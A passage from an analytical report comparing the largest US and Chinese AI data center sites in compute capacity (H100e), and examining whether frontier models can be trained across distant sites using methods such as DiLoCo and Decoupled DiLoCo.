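Some of the uncertainty in Horinger's interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e comes from the power estimate. Epoch AI's power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). An error within that range would put Horinger between 58,000 and 113,000 H100e. The occupancy rate adds about as much uncertainty, because it is an average for the whole development zone. The campus would have about 107,000 H100e if Huawei's own racks were all full and about 53,000 if they were half full.

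The figure for Colossus 2 is firmer because SpaceX listed the site's processors in its stock market filing. It installed 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200s, then 110,000 GB300s, then at least 220,000 more GB300s. At about 2.53 H100e each, they come to:

> 440,000 × 2.53 ≈ 1.11 million H100e

The filing implies at least 830 megawatts of server power by June 2026. Epoch AI estimated about 850 megawatts from the cooling equipment and 900 from the power supply, so the three figures agree to within 10%. There is no such filing to check estimates for Horinger against.

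Cottier and Bye's ratio of 14 to 1 is consistent with this 1.11 million figure. By late November, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1.475 million H100e. The increase is about four and a half times the size of Horinger.

| Colossus 2 (H100e) | If Horinger has 36,000 | If it has 81,000 | If it has 141,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11 million (mid-2026) | 31 to 1 | 14 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 1.475 million (late November) | 41 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

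At 8 to 1, the gap between these sites would be about the same as the gap in national totals. When Horinger's fourth building opens, it should raise the campus to about 104,000 H100e, which would lower the central estimate from 18 to 1 back to 14 to 1.

### China's other large sites

Horinger probably isn't China's largest site. Cottier and Bye searched the country's data center hubs broadly and found two others that are likely to match or slightly exceed it: a second Huawei campus, at Wuhu in eastern China, and one at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, run by the data center operator VNET.

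Epoch AI's *VNET Bayan Ulanqab* (2026) puts the VNET campus at 123,000 H100e and 221 megawatts, about 1.5 times as large as Horinger. Part of the difference may come from the conversion to H100e rather than the sites. Epoch AI assumes that both use mainly Ascend 910Cs, but its figures imply 1.8 kilowatts per H100e at Ulanqab and 2.1 at Horinger. At Horinger's rate, the VNET campus would have only about 105,000 H100e.

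The size of Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei is less certain. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed it at about 130,000 H100e, which would make it slightly larger than VNET's. But Cottier and Bye didn't include it among the likely rivals to Horinger in November, so Epoch AI may have lowered its estimate since. Either way, the largest measured sites in China are between 100,000 and 130,000 H100e, and Colossus 2 is 11 or 12 times as large on the central estimates.

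The largest site that Chinese companies use may be outside China. The DayOne Nusajaya campus in Johor, Malaysia, has about 280,000 H100e on the June list, more than twice as much as any measured site in China. The list doesn't include the site's users, but Oracle's large cluster for ByteDance is also in Johor. If one Chinese developer used all of Nusajaya, the gap between the largest sites used by each country's developers would be closer to 5 to 1. The November 2026 rule on remote access would make that arrangement much harder to sustain.

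### The largest American sites

The gap doesn't depend on SpaceX alone. The fifth-largest American site is still about six times as large as VNET's campus.

| Site | Users | H100e | Power for computing (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 |
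| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | ByteDance (speculative) | 123,000 | 221 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | not public | 81,000 | 170 |

The New Carlisle campus, also known as Project Rainier, has more power than Abilene but less compute because it uses Amazon's less efficient Trainium chips. In Epoch AI's November 6 ranking, New Carlisle was the world's largest site by power and Colossus 2 was second. The revision later that month reversed their order.

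The lead has changed often because the largest sites are growing quickly. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Compute per watt at the leading site has therefore improved about 1.4-fold a year.

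These records also show how long China has taken to match American cluster sizes. Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, held the record in August 2024 with about 80,000 H100e, and Horinger reached that size two years later. VNET's campus had a shorter delay, reaching 123,000 H100e in December 2025, ten months after Colossus 1 became the first American site to pass that level. But VNET's campus hasn't grown since, and the record has more than tripled.

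### The gap in 2028

Epoch AI expects Horinger to open one more building by early 2028. The building can reportedly support 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. At 76% occupancy, that would raise the campus to 141,000 H100e. Colossus 2 should reach 1.82 million H100e a year earlier, about 13 times as much.

The new building would make Horinger less efficient on paper because it would use slower Ascend 950s. It would add 135 megawatts for only 37,000 H100e, or 3.6 kilowatts per H100e, compared with 2.1 now. According to one report, which Huawei hasn't confirmed, the campus could eventually have 50 buildings. If they held as much on average as the first four do, the campus would have 1.3 million H100e, somewhat less than Colossus 2 has today.

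Comparing Horinger with Colossus 2 in 2028 leaves out the sites that will probably lead by then. In China, VNET's campus could have 388,000 H100e by September 2027, nearly three times as many as Horinger would have in 2028. In the United States, Epoch AI projected in June that Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana would have 3.7 million H100e by January 2028. On those figures, Hyperion would be between 9 and 10 times as large as VNET's campus, a slightly smaller gap than the one between today's largest sites. It would be 26 times as large as Horinger.

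Both forecasts are uncertain. VNET would need roughly 350,000 more Ascend 910Cs or their equivalent, which is about 30% of the compute Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Hyperion's figure depends on chips that do nearly twice as much arithmetic per watt as those in Colossus 2. American projects also fall behind schedule. In June Epoch AI expected Abilene, Prometheus and QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa to have about a million H100e each by mid-November. Abilene did, but Prometheus had 770,000 at the end of November, and Cedar Rapids wasn't among the five largest sites.

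### Announced sites

Chinese companies have announced facilities much larger than any that analysts have measured in China. On August 6, 2026, the green energy company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab that it calls the world's largest single AI computing facility. Global Times' *World's largest single AI computing facility enters operation in China's Ulanqab* (2026) reports a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts and support for a million GPUs. China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) adds that the campus can deliver at least a million petaflops, or 10²¹ operations per second.

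Both numbers seem to be for the campus at full capacity. A million petaflops from a million chips is one petaflop per chip, which is almost exactly the 8-bit speed of an Ascend 950. If Envision's figure is in 8-bit operations, the full campus would have about 500,000 H100e, four times as many as VNET's, and the gap with Colossus 2 would fall to 3 to 1. But a million chips would be two thirds of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Envision builds and powers data centers for technology companies, and neither report gives the number of chips Envision's customers have installed.

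Z.AI's facility has the same problem. In July, Bloomberg reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the company had finished a 1-gigawatt data center with only Chinese chips and had turned on part of it. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* relays the report and notes that the source didn't disclose the location, the cost or the chip supplier. The supplier appears to be Huawei, judging by Z.AI's recent models. A full gigawatt of computing equipment would provide about 480,000 H100e if it used 910Cs, or 270,000 if it used Ascend 950s. If the gigawatt includes cooling and other overhead, the range falls to 200,000–340,000 H100e. The part now running could be far smaller.

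Huawei's 524,000-chip Atlas 950 SuperCluster was due in the last quarter of 2026. It would need about 930 megawatts if each chip used about 1.8 kilowatts, as Epoch AI assumes for Horinger's next building. That is more than four times the power of VNET's campus. Horinger's first building for Ascend 950s won't open until 2028. Huawei has started selling smaller Ascend 950 clusters, but the full SuperCluster looks late unless Huawei has built it somewhere analysts haven't found.

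| Facility | Announced size | H100e if full | Chips needed, as a share of Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envision, Ulanqab | 2 gigawatts, 1 million chips | about 500,000 | 67% |
| Z.AI, location undisclosed | 1 gigawatt | 200,000–480,000 | 27%–44% |
| Atlas 950 SuperCluster | 524,000 chips | 265,000 | 35% |

Huawei couldn't fill all three with its 2026 output even if it sold to nobody else, unless the SuperCluster is meant for one of the other two sites. It also has other customers, including DeepSeek, which wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for inference at a site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026). Tom's Hardware concludes that China can put up a 1-gigawatt building much faster than it can make the chips to use that much power.

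Companies elsewhere also announce construction progress early. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares statements by Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, with photographs of its site in Ajman. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but a photograph from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. SpaceX's account of Colossus 2 deserves more trust because it comes from a filing to a securities regulator and the cooling equipment and turbines outside the buildings support it.

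### One site, several clusters

The measured size of a site can still overstate the size of the largest cluster, because Epoch AI counts nearby buildings together even if no network connects them.

SpaceX's filing describes a first and a second cluster at Colossus 2, each with 110,000 processors, and then an expansion with at least 220,000 more. Each of the first two clusters has about 278,000 H100e, and the expansion has 556,000. SpaceX may have joined them all into one network or may run them separately. At Horinger, the largest working building has about 40,000 H100e, and Huawei may or may not have linked it to the other buildings.

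| What works as one cluster (mid-2026) | Colossus 2 | Horinger | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at both sites | 1.11 million | 81,000 | 14 to 1 |
| The largest stage and the largest building | 556,000 | 40,000 | 14 to 1 |
| 110,000 processors at Colossus 2, all of Horinger | 278,000 | 81,000 | 3 to 1 |
| All of Colossus 2, one building at Horinger | 1.11 million | 40,000 | 28 to 1 |

If both companies divide their sites in a similar way, the ratio stays at 14 to 1. If only one company divides its site, the ratio between their clusters could be as small as 3 to 1 or as large as 28 to 1. This uncertainty is about as large as the uncertainty over how many chips Horinger has, and counting cooling towers more accurately won't reduce it.

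Reports suggest that Chinese training clusters are much smaller than the data center sites. Bloomberg's source said that Z.AI has several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 10,000 chips need 15 megawatts, or 1.5% of the gigawatt that Z.AI's data center can reportedly supply. Meituan's training cluster, which Cunningham examined, is perhaps 20,000 H100e. Huawei could have a cluster twice that size at Horinger, even if a network connects only the chips in the largest building.

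The word "cluster" can also refer to a whole city's data centers. OODAloop, a technology news site, describes a "mega-cluster" in Wuhu where 15 companies, including Huawei, have built data centers at a total cost of $37 billion. China Daily reports that Ulanqab has attracted 89 data center projects. Adding up either city's chips would give a local version of a national total rather than the size of one training cluster, since competing companies have little reason to connect their machines.

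Companies also share sites, as Anthropic and the coding company Cursor do with SpaceX at Colossus 2. Anthropic's share, about 95,000 GPUs under the June terms, is slightly smaller than one of the 110,000-processor clusters, so SpaceX may have given Anthropic most of one. That would leave SpaceX's other clusters intact for its own training.

### What a photograph can't show

Ordinary satellite cameras record sunlight reflected from roofs and the ground. The Federation of American Scientists report explains that they can't see chips, racks or indoor cooling equipment. They also can't measure fan speed, so analysts have to assume typical performance. For the original Colossus site, this method gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

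The estimate depends even more on the type of chip than on the power. VNET's 221 megawatts would support 123,000 H100e with Ascend 910Cs but about 260,000 with the Nvidia chips that SpaceX uses. Epoch AI reasonably assumes Huawei chips, since export controls ban those Nvidia chips, but smugglers have brought many Nvidia chips into China and a photograph wouldn't reveal them. Epoch AI also labels ByteDance's role at the campus speculative. VNET says that the campus handles work related to training but doesn't say how much of the campus is used for it.

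Moving fans and water vapor indicate that computers are running, but not whether they are training a model, answering users or doing both in different halls. Heat-detecting cameras could at least measure how heavily a site is being used. The satellite company SatVu launched one in March 2026 that can pick out details as small as 3.5 meters. Networks are even harder to see, because the cables between buildings can run underground. Photographs taken during construction sometimes help, since the foundations can show where rows of racks will go.

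Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that these limits make satellite images a weak way to track computing power. In its report, the federation accepts most of their points but defends the images as a check on what companies say about construction. The Horinger case supports both views. The photographs reliably show that Huawei has finished four heavily cooled buildings, but estimating the number of chips inside requires sales estimates and an occupancy rate for the whole district.

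Analysts could also have missed a larger site. Smaller data centers can be inside ordinary industrial buildings, and even large ones are hard to find without a tip. But the supply of chips limits how large a hidden Chinese site could be. A site with every Huawei 910C sold by March 2026 would have about 690,000 H100e, less than half as many as Colossus 2. By ChinaTalk's estimate, China would have to gather about four fifths of the AI compute on its territory, including the Nvidia chips, to match Colossus 2.

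## Whether a frontier model must be trained at one site

The largest site limits the size of a training run only if the run has to stay at one site, and strictly speaking it doesn't. Google and OpenAI have each trained leading models in several data centers at once, and in 2026 Google reported training a small model across four American regions over fairly ordinary network links. But no developer has disclosed a frontier pretraining run across sites hundreds of kilometers apart, and the two 2026 models discussed below, whose training locations are known, were each trained at one site.

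### Exchanges within a copy and between copies

A large model doesn't fit in the memory of one chip, so engineers split each copy across many. Often several chips share the arithmetic of each layer, one of the model's successive stages of calculation, and have to combine their results before the next layer can start. Suppose a model has 100 layers and the chips combine results four times per layer, twice on the way forward through the model and twice on the way back, when they calculate corrections. That makes 400 exchanges for each portion of data. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so the exchanges would take at least 2 seconds if half the chips were 1,000 km away, compared with 0.2 milliseconds across 100 meters. A training step processes many portions of data in turn, so the distant chips would be idle nearly all the time.

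These exchanges also move a lot of data. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, puts the speed of links inside a server at hundreds of gigabytes per second and that of links between servers at tens. Engineers therefore try to place the chips that share a layer in the same server or rack.

Separate copies of the model exchange data far less often. In the usual arrangement, called data parallelism, each copy processes its own share of the training data and computes gradients, which indicate how to adjust each parameter. The chips combine these gradients only once per step, and a step in a very large run can take 10 or 20 seconds.

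*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system tested on about 98,000 GPUs in a network that spans several neighboring buildings. A message between buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack, so Meta keeps each copy of the model, which occupies thousands of GPUs, inside one building and sends only gradients between buildings. Salpekar and colleagues think a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs inevitably spans several buildings. The largest "single" clusters are therefore already spread out, though only over short distances.

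### Bandwidth and delay between sites

The speed a link needs depends on the size of the model and on how often its copies exchange updates. Take a model with a trillion parameters and an update of 2 bytes for each:

> 1 trillion × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes

Sites can pass updates around a ring. Each site sends its neighbor pieces of the running total, then pieces of the finished sum, so with many sites each one sends nearly twice the size of the update, or about 4 terabytes. If a step takes 10 seconds and the exchange has to keep pace:

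> 4 terabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10 seconds = 3.2 terabits per second

If the sites exchange updates only once every 100 steps, the average falls to 32 gigabits per second.

Both figures assume that the chips keep computing while the updates travel. In ordinary synchronous training they mostly can't, because the next step starts from the updated parameters. To keep the wait to 5% of a 10-second step, the whole exchange has to finish in half a second, which requires a bandwidth of 64 terabits per second.

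| How a trillion-parameter model exchanges updates (10-second steps) | Bandwidth |
|---|---|
| Every step, with a wait of at most half a second | 64 terabits per second |
| Every step, while the chips keep computing | 3.2 terabits per second |
| One twenty-fourth of the model at every step | 133 gigabits per second |
| Every 100 steps, on average | 32 gigabits per second |
| The same, with updates compressed to a quarter of the size | 8 gigabits per second |

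A company with its own fiber could meet even the bandwidth requirement in the top row. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* assumes that one pair of optical fibers carries 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second each, or about 51 terabits per second in total. Two pairs would be enough for a trillion-parameter model, and a long-distance cable can hold a hundred or more pairs. A developer with only a few spare gigabits per second between its data centers needs a different training method.

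Delay is a smaller problem. A signal takes 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000 km of fiber and 24 milliseconds to cover 4,800 km. Even if an exchange had to cross the longer route four times, the delay would be about 1% of a 10-second training step.

### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a method that researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Every site starts from the same parameters, θ, and trains its own copy for H steps on its own data. The sites then work out how far each copy has moved, average those changes and use the average to update a shared model:

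> Δ = average over all sites of (θ at the last exchange − θ at this site now)
>
> new θ = OuterOpt(θ at the last exchange, Δ)

OuterOpt is the rule for applying the average change, Δ. If it simply subtracts Δ, the new model is the average of the sites' models. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, and its inventors found that this gives much better models. Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.96. Δ is then 0.07, so plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.93. If the parameter had also been falling in earlier rounds, momentum would take it lower, perhaps to 0.90. Every site then starts the next round from the new value.

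With H at 100, the sites send a hundredth as much data. But each copy of the model drifts while its site trains alone, so the average change is less like the one that sites in constant contact would have made. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* that results get worse as the number of sites grows and as the exchanges become rarer.

The original DiLoCo lowers average traffic but not peak traffic, because it sends the whole update in one burst. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends their updates one at a time while the chips keep training.

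### Decoupled DiLoCo

Both versions still make every site wait for the slowest one, and a breakdown at one site can halt them all. Google DeepMind removed that constraint in April 2026, in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Its system consists of several "learners", groups of chips that each train their own copy, and a "syncer", a program on ordinary processors that combines their work. In the main tests the model had 24 fragments, and training went like this:

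1. Each learner trains on its own data without waiting for the others. After every step it reports to the syncer how many steps it has taken and how many tokens, or fragments of text, it has processed.
2. At every step, one of the 24 fragments comes due for an update. The syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, has reported. Google usually set the quorum at one.
3. If there is time to spare, the syncer waits a little longer so that it can include more learners.
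4. The syncer collects the fragment from those learners, weights their changes, combines them and applies the outer update.
5. The syncer sends the new fragment to all the learners, which overwrite their own version and carry on.

The weight of a learner's contribution depends on how much data it has processed and how large its steps were:

> weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

A learner that takes 24 steps of 2 million tokens each processes 48 million tokens and gets a weight of 48 × 2 = 96. A learner running at half the speed takes 12 steps of the same size and gets a weight of 24 × 2 = 48. One that has lost half its chips might take 24 steps of 1 million tokens and get a weight of 24 × 1 = 24. The last two process the same amount of data, but the formula gives the third learner half the weight of the second because smaller steps produce noisier corrections.

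The extra wait in step 3 is important. Google mixed two generations of its TPU chips, so some learners ran faster than others. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, goodput was 84%. A quorum of one raised goodput to 100%, but the model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7 because the syncer was mostly updating from one learner at a time. With the short extra wait, the score recovered to 37.0 and goodput stayed at 100%.

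For the test over long distances, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model with three learners in the West, two in the Great Plains, two in the South and one in the Midwest. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the work (Douillard 2026), reports that the links ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second and describes this as achievable with the connections data centers already have. The run went about as fast as one with all eight learners in the same data center. Ordinary data parallelism over the same links was at least 10 times slower, though the team calls this comparison somewhat contrived because a developer planning such a run would reserve more bandwidth. At the same step time, a trillion-parameter model would need about 83 times the bandwidth, or 170 to 420 gigabits per second, which is less than the capacity of one of the 64 channels in a fiber pair.

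A chart in the announcement also shows that data parallelism needs 198 gigabits per second and Decoupled DiLoCo only 0.84. The figures come from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight data centers. Of the 236-fold saving, a factor of 24 comes from sending one fragment at a time and a factor of about 4 from compressing each 16-bit number to 4 bits. The remaining factor of 2.5 presumably comes from sending data while the chips compute. In a separate test on a smaller model, compressing to 4 bits raised the model's prediction error by only 0.09%, but compressing to 2 bits raised it by 32%, so there is little left to gain from further compression.

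#### Goodput at a million chips

Google designed the system mainly to cope with hardware failures, and only secondarily to work over long distances. With a million chips, something is nearly always broken. In data parallelism, a failure interrupts the whole run, since even "elastic" software has to pause before continuing with fewer chips, whereas with eight learners it interrupts only one eighth of the run.

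| Simulated chips | Goodput, one learner (elastic) | Two learners | Eight learners | Sixteen learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 88% | 94% | 98% | 99% |
| 300,000 | 80% | 88% | 96% | 98% |
| 1.2 million | 58% | 70% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 40% | 54% | 80% | 86% |

(Douillard's announcement compares the 88% with a baseline of 27%, which is for software that can't continue without the failed chips. The 58% is the fairer comparison.)

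Google only simulated the million chips. Its physical runs used thousands of chips, and the researchers reduced the amount of data per step to imitate the effect of failures on a much larger system. The models were also small. The largest test with a published amount of data trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. At about six operations per parameter per token, that is 3 × 10²² operations. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 17,000 times as many.

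The simulation also assumes that each chip fails once a year on average, so a cluster of 1.2 million chips would have a failure every 26 seconds. Meta's experience suggests a lower rate. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, or one per GPU every 3.4 years. At Meta's rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 350,000 chips do in Google's simulation, where the two goodput figures are closer to 96% and 80%.

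Even at Meta's failure rate, full restarts, which take 10 minutes at that scale, would leave only 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44%. Meta restarts only the affected copy of the model, which cuts the stall to 3 minutes and raises the useful share to 80%. Developers therefore have good reason to make the copies less dependent on each other even within one site. Once their software works that way, adding a distant site takes less additional work.

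Loosely connected learners can also use chips that are free for only part of the day. In another Google test, a run with four permanent learners expanded at times to sixteen, to imitate the rise in spare capacity overnight. It finished in 62% of the original time and produced a model about as good. Data parallelism with the same extra chips took 80% of the original time, because it had to pause whenever chips joined. The model had only 2 billion parameters, but if the result holds at larger scale, a developer could count some of the chips that serve users by day toward its training runs.

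### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

Epoch AI's design for a very large run uses ordinary synchronous training instead of DiLoCo, and adds enough fiber between sites to make the distance tolerable.

Epoch AI found no American gas plant with more than about 800 megawatts of spare capacity, so no single plant could supply the 10 gigawatts its design needs. It picked 23 existing plants in the eastern half of the country, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and imagined a data center beside each one and a 4,800 km fiber network connecting them. The sites would hold about 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200-generation GPUs. At 30% utilization, the GPUs could perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations in about 100 days, 100 times as many as Grok 4's training took.

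Epoch AI assumes a model with 72 trillion parameters, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. Each step processes a batch of 1.1 billion tokens:

> 2,000 trillion ÷ 1.1 billion ≈ 1.8 million steps
>
> 100 days ÷ 1.8 million ≈ 4.8 seconds per step

To lengthen the run by no more than 5%, each exchange has to take less than about 250 milliseconds. The update is 144 terabytes, and the ring runs in both directions at once, so each link has to carry the equivalent of one full update each way. At 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) per second that takes 192 milliseconds. The delay in the fiber adds 24:

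> 192 + 24 = 216 milliseconds

Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fiber, mostly for digging along highways, and $120 million for switches. The buildings would cost around $90 billion and the servers $150 billion, so even if the network cost ten times Epoch AI's estimate, it would add less than 2% to their combined cost.

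The batch size is a shakier assumption. A bigger batch means fewer steps and fewer exchanges, but beyond some size the extra data in each step is mostly wasted. Epoch AI extrapolates its batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from research on much smaller runs, while DeepSeek used at most 63 million for its V3 model. With batches that small, Epoch AI's run would need a step every 0.27 seconds, and an exchange of 216 milliseconds would lengthen training by about 80%. More fiber could shorten the exchange but not the 24-millisecond delay, which alone would add 9%. Epoch AI's much larger dataset justifies a larger batch than DeepSeek's, so the slowdown is probably nearer to Epoch AI's 5% than to 80%.

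Epoch AI concludes that training a model across several sites is feasible but that companies will avoid it for as long as they can. A single campus is simpler to run, has fewer links that can fail, and would suit any future training method that needs more communication. A network across state lines also needs permits in each state. Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of up to a few gigawatts first, and to spread runs over several sites once they want more than about 10 gigawatts. If the record for power at one site keeps doubling every ten months, from about 1.25 gigawatts now, it will reach 10 gigawatts around the middle of 2029.

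### What developers have disclosed

Developers have already trained large models across multiple data centers. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) list Google's Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as examples, and add that the distances between the data centers aren't public. Epoch AI says that Google trained Gemini 2.5 by dividing the data among several nearby buildings, which is close to what Meta does. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. These cases show that training can extend beyond one building, but they don't show whether anyone has trained a leading model over a distance that would matter for comparing countries.

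In late 2025, Microsoft opened a data center near Atlanta, the second of its Fairwater sites, and connected it to the first, in Wisconsin. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the two as parts of an "AI superfactory" that can train a single model. They are a little over 1,000 km apart, so light takes at least 5 milliseconds to travel between them through fiber. In a year, the company added 120,000 miles of fiber reserved for AI traffic, some of it new and some bought long ago for other uses.

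Microsoft gives land and power as the reasons for building so far apart. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud business, said that training now needs several regions and that "nobody's really run into that problem yet" because nobody else had reached Microsoft's scale. Each site is still enormous. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale*, a site's GPUs form one cluster on a single network, and the buildings have two stories to keep the cables short. These choices suggest that Microsoft expects distance to keep mattering.

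Microsoft didn't describe a finished model trained across both sites in either announcement. It could hardly have done so at the time, because it didn't complete the Wisconsin data center until June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). The link between the sites shows that Microsoft thinks it will need joint training runs and was willing to spend heavily on the possibility.

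However, the clearest disclosure about a 2026 frontier model describes training at one site. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age* says that the company trained GPT-5.5, then its best model, at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI now puts Abilene at about 1.02 million H100e, though the site was still growing when OpenAI trained the model. OpenAI didn't say how much of Abilene the run used, or whether other sites helped with stages such as reinforcement learning, which are easier to split between sites. In *TensorHub* (2026), for example, one data center trains a model while another generates its practice attempts.

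Microsoft's own model is weaker evidence. MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft AI (2026) describes as having a trillion parameters, was trained at one site on 8,192 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. That is about 21,000 H100e, or 2% of Abilene's compute. A run that small didn't need a second site, so we can't infer from it whether the Fairwater network works.

### What distance still costs

The most important cost is in learning. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that going from one group of chips to eight under DiLoCo has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, then 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster. The same rule gives a rough idea of what a million H100e would be worth at different numbers of equal sites:

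| Sites | H100e at each | Equivalent in one cluster | Gain over using one of the sites alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | – |
| 2 | 500,000 | 870,000 | 1.7 times |
| 8 | 125,000 | 670,000 | 5.3 times |
| 50 | 20,000 | 470,000 | 23 times |

A developer would always prefer a single cluster, but a developer whose chips are already at eight sites gains far more than it loses by joining the sites.

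The table is probably too pessimistic for large models. In Google's tests, eight learners produced about the same scores as data parallelism. The 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 under data parallelism. Google also found that the method compares better with data parallelism as training runs get longer. Results after further training were mixed, with lower scores on a test of general knowledge and higher ones on math. Horoi and colleagues found a better way to combine the sites' changes, which reduces the loss when there are many sites. They tested it with up to 128 groups of chips, but only on models with 178 million to 1 billion parameters.

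Less careful setups lose more model quality. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a DiLoCo run on three supercomputers with different hardware. The model ended with a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for one trained at a single site. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. Communication time doesn't explain the gap, since it added only 6% to the running time when the machines exchanged updates every 1,000 steps. The researchers value such runs because they let scientists use scattered allotments of computer time, not because the results are competitive.

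Synchronous training over dedicated fiber avoids this loss because the arithmetic is the same as in one cluster, but it requires a network like Microsoft's and work to keep it running. Even short distances can cause trouble, as SpaceX's engineers reportedly found with Colossus 1. Decoupled DiLoCo should handle network delays and mismatched chips better, but nobody has publicly tried it on a frontier model.

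Joining sites doesn't remove the need for large ones. The smallest site in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design would have 300 megawatts of power and about 110,000 GPUs, or 275,000 H100e. That is more than twice the size of any site that analysts have measured in China. Using smaller sites would mean building and maintaining more links, and under DiLoCo it would also increase the learning loss. Each site normally has to hold at least one full copy of the model, which sets a minimum size. For models made up of many "experts", specialized parts of which only a few work on any given token, *FoMoE* (2026) proposes lowering that minimum by storing only some of the experts at each site.

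The most decentralized training projects are networks of volunteers and small companies that pool their chips over the internet. Typical home connections upload about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek's V3 over such links with ordinary data parallelism would take 5,000 years. DiLoCo and compression make these projects possible, and the compute used in their largest runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. But as of December 2025 those runs had used about a thousandth of the compute used for the largest models, and Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade. The main difficulty is gathering enough chips. A country couldn't use its total national compute to train a frontier model this way, because most of its AI chips belong to companies with other plans for them.

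### How far the largest site still limits a run

A developer's largest possible training run is now somewhere between the capacity of its largest site and that of its whole fleet. OpenAI, for example, uses Abilene and Fairwater Atlanta, which together have about 1.79 million H100e. That is 1.75 times as many as Abilene alone and about a fifth more than SpaceX's Colossus 2. OpenAI shares Atlanta with Microsoft, and the two sites may not have a suitable link. But if OpenAI could use both for one run, its largest possible run would exceed SpaceX's, even after a loss of the size shown in the table. The largest single site therefore doesn't reliably show which American company could attempt the largest run.

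A correction of that size would not change the ranking of the two countries, but it could change the gap between them. If training across distant sites were as efficient as training at one, the right comparison would be total compute, and the gap would be perhaps 4 to 1 instead of the 12 to 1 between the largest measured sites. Current practice is much closer to single-site training. The one frontier run from 2026 with a known location fit on one campus, and American developers can probably keep building bigger campuses for another two or three years. A developer whose chips are spread across many medium-sized sites has more to gain from linking them, though a developer in China would also have to work with weaker chips and less mature software.

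In an emergency, DiLoCo strengthens the case for using national totals. A government that had taken over several large sites could begin a joint run over links of a few hundred gigabits per second, without waiting to lay fiber or move chips. The run would lose some learning efficiency, and developers have tested these methods only on small models. But starting a joint run could still be much faster than building a new site.

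Limits on cluster size also become somewhat less effective. Kryś and colleagues warn of "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run among several cloud companies so that no part is large enough to attract attention. For example, a Chinese company could rent 70,000 H200s in separate groups of 700 under the November 2026 rule on remote access. With DiLoCo, and by the same rough rule of thumb for learning losses, these chips could do the work of about 28,000 in one place, or 40 times as many as in one group. A joint run might break the remote-access rule, which counts networked data centers as one, but officials would have to notice it. INTELLECT-1, a DiLoCo run over the internet, exchanged updates only every 38 minutes, and Kryś and colleagues expect such traffic to be hard to spot unless cloud companies share information.

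## Whether China's scattered chips can train one model

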